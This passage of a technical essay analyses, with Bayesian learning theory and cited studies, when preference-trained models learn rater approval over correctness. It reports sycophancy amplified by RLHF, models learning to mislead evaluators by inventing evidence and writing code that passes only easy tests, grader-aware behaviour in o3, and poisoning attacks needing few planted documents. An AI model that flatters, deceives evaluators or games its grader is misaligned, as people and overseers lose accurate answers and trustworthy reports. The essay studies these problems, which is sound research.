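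Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that a two-part message like Alice's can achieve this length. They also compared estimates of λ with how far they could compress real language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters before performance suffered. When they compressed the models by rounding the weights, the two measures were linearly related over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, but the estimates seem to track something like description length.

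In the break-even formula, Δ was a fixed number. If goodness and approval correspond to regions with different learning coefficients, the gap becomes

Δ = (λ_approval − λ_goodness) · log₂ n

and grows slowly with the dataset. With an invented difference of 60 between the coefficients and random errors at 25%, the break-even count changes as follows:

| Comparisons | Prior gap | Break-even count | Share of the dataset |
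|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 1,000 bits | about 1,260 | 1.3% |
| 1 million | about 1,200 bits | about 1,510 | 0.15% |
| 10 million | about 1,400 bits | about 1,760 | 0.018% |

A hundredfold increase in data raises the count by only 40%, so larger datasets still favour approval. The full formula also has a term that grows even more slowly and a remainder that doesn't grow with n. For a pretrained model, the remainder could be large because the starting weights may be much closer to one region than the other.

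The theory also suggests a rough check on the size of Δ. Urdshals and colleagues mention earlier work in which adjusting 200 parameters was enough to fine-tune a 335-million-parameter language model to 90% of its full performance on a task. With 200 parameters, λ is at most 100, so learning the task from 100,000 examples would take at most about 1,660 bits. If goodness and approval were both about this easy to learn, the gap between them would be far below 100,000 bits. This is weak evidence because it comes from one task and an old, small model, but it fits the range of 25 to 1,000 bits better than it fits 100,000.

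Free energy predicts that the Bayesian learner will jump abruptly from one region of weights to another at some critical number of examples, as *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) explains. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) use this theory to predict how much each training example matters at different times. A small network in their experiments first learned to separate animals from plants, and then mammals from birds. Examples of dogs helped it learn about sparrows in the first stage but hindered it in the second.

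The order of the labels makes no difference to a Bayesian learner with a fixed set of hypotheses, but it did matter for this network. When Lee and colleagues removed an example for only part of training, the removal had the largest effect at the stage their theory had predicted. Under the theory, an example's influence can also peak when two solutions are about equally probable, especially if the solutions disagree on that example. In preference data, those examples would be the cases where goodness and approval disagree. A few hundred expert labels might therefore have more effect near the crossover from goodness to approval than at the start of training, though nobody appears to have tested this on preference data.

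### Repeated passes, early stopping and the learning rate

The Bayesian calculation counts each label once, but a network can train on the same label many times. If each repeat pass over the data had the same effect as new labels, three passes would triple the evidence from each disagreement case. With a gap of 1,000 bits, approval would then need about 420 distinct cases instead of 1,260.

With more passes, memorising individual labels also becomes worthwhile. An error that takes 2 bits to encode on one pass takes 18 over nine passes, slightly more than the 17 needed to pick out one comparison from 100,000. A network could then keep the goodness target and store the errors as exceptions. If the dataset has fewer than about 140 disagreement cases, memorising becomes worthwhile after fewer passes than learning approval does. These numbers rest on the crude assumption that a repeated label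 counts exactly like a new one, but they illustrate why extra passes don't always favour approval.

Stopping early has the opposite effect, because it limits how much evidence the learner receives. If a dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 2,000 disagreement cases, a learner stopped after 60% of the first pass would have seen about 1,200 of them, just below the break-even count. Stopping at the right time also helped in the weak-to-strong experiments.

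The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, changes the balance less obviously. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant learning rate first moves towards a good solution and then keeps moving around near it. With suitable settings, the weights it visits approximate a sample from the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution that results from combining the prior with the data.

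*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes the bouncing as a temperature. At a temperature of 1, the network samples from the true posterior. At a temperature of 2, differences in fit count half as much, while the volume of each region counts the same, so the break-even count would double from about 1,260 to 2,520. At a temperature of 0.5, it would fall to 630. A higher learning rate raises the temperature, so it should favor the simpler target. The result assumes that SGD noise is constant and equally strong in every direction, which is not true of real networks.

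Developers usually reduce the learning rate as training goes on, which lowers the temperature and gives more weight to fit. But small steps can leave a network stuck with the solution it already has. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues found that reducing the learning rate made their transformers follow the Bayesian prediction more closely, although the benefit faded later in training.

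Weight decay penalises large weights, which corresponds to a prior that favours small ones. In a network trained from scratch, this often favours simple solutions. But in a pretrained reward model, standard weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values, so it may not make approval harder to learn than goodness.

### Does the count matter more than the share?

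According to the break-even formula, a dataset ten times larger needs the same number of disagreement cases, so the required share falls tenfold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that evidence builds up more slowly in their transformers than the formula assumes. Their model of the networks multiplies the difference in average loss between two strategies by N^(1−α) instead of N, where N is the amount of training and α is a number between 0 and 1 that they fitted to the networks' behaviour.

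If this applies to preference data, the break-even count would grow in proportion to N^α. Only the number of disagreement cases matters when α is 0, and only their share matters when α is 1. With an invented value of 0.3, ten times as much data doubles the count from 1,260 to about 2,500, so the required share falls to about a fifth of what it was. The same slowing might help explain why networks needed more errors than the formula predicted in Krestnikov's experiments.

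Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks penalised complexity less, so they switched to the more complex strategy sooner. If this holds for reward models, a larger one would need fewer errors to learn approval. The weak-to-strong experiments suggested the opposite, perhaps because large students had no easy way to represent a small model's confusions. But a large reward model that knows a lot about people might be more like the wider transformers, which had a better-fitting strategy they could learn given enough capacity.

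The best-known evidence that the number of bad examples matters comes from security research. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about the same number of planted documents altered models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more data.

This is only indirect evidence about rater errors. An attacker designs planted documents to be consistent, whereas systematic errors are mixed with random ones and sometimes with correct labels on the same kind of comparison. A hidden behaviour can also exist alongside the rest of what the model has learned, like one entry in a list of exceptions, so it doesn't have to replace a simpler target. And the count might rise with dataset size and fall with model size, as the results with small transformers suggest.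 Since the models grew along with their datasets, these two effects could have cancelled out.

### The starting model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the penalty for moving the policy away from the starting model acts as a prior. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

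where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, r is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The starting model supplies the prior, and the reward divided by β plays the part of the log-likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof, which is short. The training objective equals a constant minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and π*, so it is highest when the two are the same.

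Suppose a starting model chooses between only two answers about Vanuatu, giving Port Vila 80% of the time and Luganville 20%. In the first example of shared rater error, the reward model learned to score the confident wrong answer, Luganville, two points higher. The best policy then says Luganville about 23% of the time when β is 10, 40% when β is 2, 65% when β is 1, and 93% when β is 0.5. In bits, the prior favours Port Vila by 2, and the reward favours Luganville by about 2.9 divided by β.

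More preference labels change this calculation only if they change the reward model's scores, so the policy stage has no break-even count of its own. A reward model that has learned the approval target penalises Port Vila by the same two points whether it was trained on 2,000 disagreement cases or 200,000.

The penalty is also a prior over responses, whereas the reward model calculation used a prior over targets. It discourages responses that the starting model would rarely write, but does little to prevent mistakes that the starting model often makes. It is also the same for two policies that write the same responses for different reasons.

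Real training only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. In experiments it cites, the penalty raised the measured reward at a given distance but not the true reward. So, as in reward-model training, much of the protection may come from stopping training early enough.

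### Training on the policy's own responses

The largest departure from the Bayesian calculation is that reinforcement learning changes the data. If an error earns reward, the policy produces more responses that exploit it, as happened in the experiments with a faulty arithmetic grader.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula for the best policy to work out when this happens with agreement. In the table's example, a prompt reveals a user's false belief. The starting model agrees with the user in 10% of its responses and corrects the user in the rest, and the reward model scores every agreeing response one point higher than every correction. The table shows the best policy for several values of β and how often two responses drawn from that policy would include one that agrees and one that corrects.

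| Policy | Responses that agree | Pairs with one of each |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 18% |
| β = 1 | 23% | 36% |
| β = 0.5 | 45% | 50% |
| β = 0.25 | 86% | 24% |

Some developers collect fresh comparisons from the updated policy and use them to retrain the reward model. If raters tend to prefer agreement on these prompts, each mixed pair, in which only one response agrees with the user, is a disagreement case. A thousand new comparisons would contain about 180 of these cases at first, but about 500 once the policy agrees with the user half the time. The retrained reward model would then reach its break-even count much sooner than expected from the original dataset. If nearly all responses agree with the user, fewer fresh pairs are mixed, and the reward model mainly learns from the fresh pairs which kind of agreement raters like best.

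In this example, every agreeing response had the same advantage. More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement becomes more common on a prompt exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than corrections. When β is large, this roughly means that agreeing responses have a higher average reward. When β is small, a few responses with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

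For example, suppose all corrections score 0, while 99% of agreeing responses score −1 and the other 1% score 3. Corrections score higher on average, and with β at 1, agreement falls from 10% to 6%. But with β at 0.5, agreement rises to 32%, and nearly all of the agreeing responses come from the 1% that score 3. An error too rare to matter much in the preference data can therefore dominate the policy's behaviour.

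They also trace the reward gap back to the raters. With unlimited data and a Bradley-Terry model that can represent the raters' choices exactly, the reward model favours agreement on average if the log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing response over a correction are positive on average. Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs and still have negative average log-odds, for example if they choose it 55% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs but only 5% of the time in the rest. Because the analysis assumes unlimited data, the prior gap has no effect and a bias of any size enters the reward model. The break-even formula gives the same result as the number of cases grows without limit.

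Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in practice. They added a user's wrong suggestion, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Public reward models gave agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a different model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common on the prompts where the reward models had favoured it and less common on the others. A model also agreed with users' errors more often after reinforcement learning than before.

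So optimisation doesn't always make a policy more sycophantic, and on most of these prompts it made the policy less so. A reward model may also favour a wrong answer because it can't identify the right one, rather than because it has learned approval. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has few such responses to reinforce, and a modest reward gap has little effect.

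Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with a user who is wrong. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its starting level, which is one point in the table's example. The method requires a reliable detector of agreement, which a policy might learn to evade, and it corrects only the biases that developers have thought to list.

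### Learning to convince evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy trained on imperfect rewards would also fool people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried a reward model trained on judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

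| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong outputs far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards.

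A later article on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the story experiments. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the stories. In a repeat of the original training with the general reward model, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

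The replication then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When the same text was left out again but the newer model and the reasoning step were kept, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still didn't increase at its expense. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, but the replication didn't test whether the newer model or the reasoning step was responsible for the change.

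A reward model that isn't given the story can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it can't learn the goodness target for these questions, however accurate its labels are. It can learn only which arguments sound convincing. The original story experiments therefore weren't an even test of whether the policy would learn goodness or approval. The replication didn't repeat the human evaluations, the task-specific reward model or the programming training, but it found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to check.

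*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports higher ratings alongside more misleading language. After RLHF, an evaluator gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses. On political questions, the model used weasel words about 9.8% more and made unverified claims about 4.2% more. These changes are smaller than the large effects in the story experiments and may better reflect ordinary training, but the two studies measure different things.

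### Pleasing raters without aiming to please them

A policy can learn to write what raters approve of without representing approval. A reward model has to predict which response raters chose, so representing the raters more accurately reduces its loss, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning doesn't have to predict ratings. When a response scores well, training strengthens whatever processes inside the network produced it, such as a habit of sounding confident.

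In the programming experiment, for example, the models trained on easy tests, and their code passed tests that evaluators wrote later, which also tended to be easy. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests, but a habit of writing code that handles simple inputs would be enough to pass both, without any knowledge of who would check the code or how.

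The same objection applies to DPO, even though the policy itself fits the preference labels. DPO calculates its prediction from how probable the policy makes each response, so a policy can predict that raters will prefer confident answers just by becoming more likely to write them. The break-even calculation can still describe which pattern of responses the policy learns, but we can't tell from that pattern whether the policy has a concept of the rater.

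Habits are less useful when training covers many kinds of mistake. A policy that had to exploit 400 combinations of subject and style might do so more easily with a general idea of what raters overlook, for the same reason that a reward model would. The late checkpoint of o3 changed its behaviour when it read new claims about what the grader rewarded, so some policies clearly represent their graders. But o3 had a long training run with automated graders, and a chatbot trained briefly on preference labels may have had much less need for a general aim. If the chatbot had learned only a habit of flattery, it would keep flattering people after reading that its raters had come to dislike flattery.
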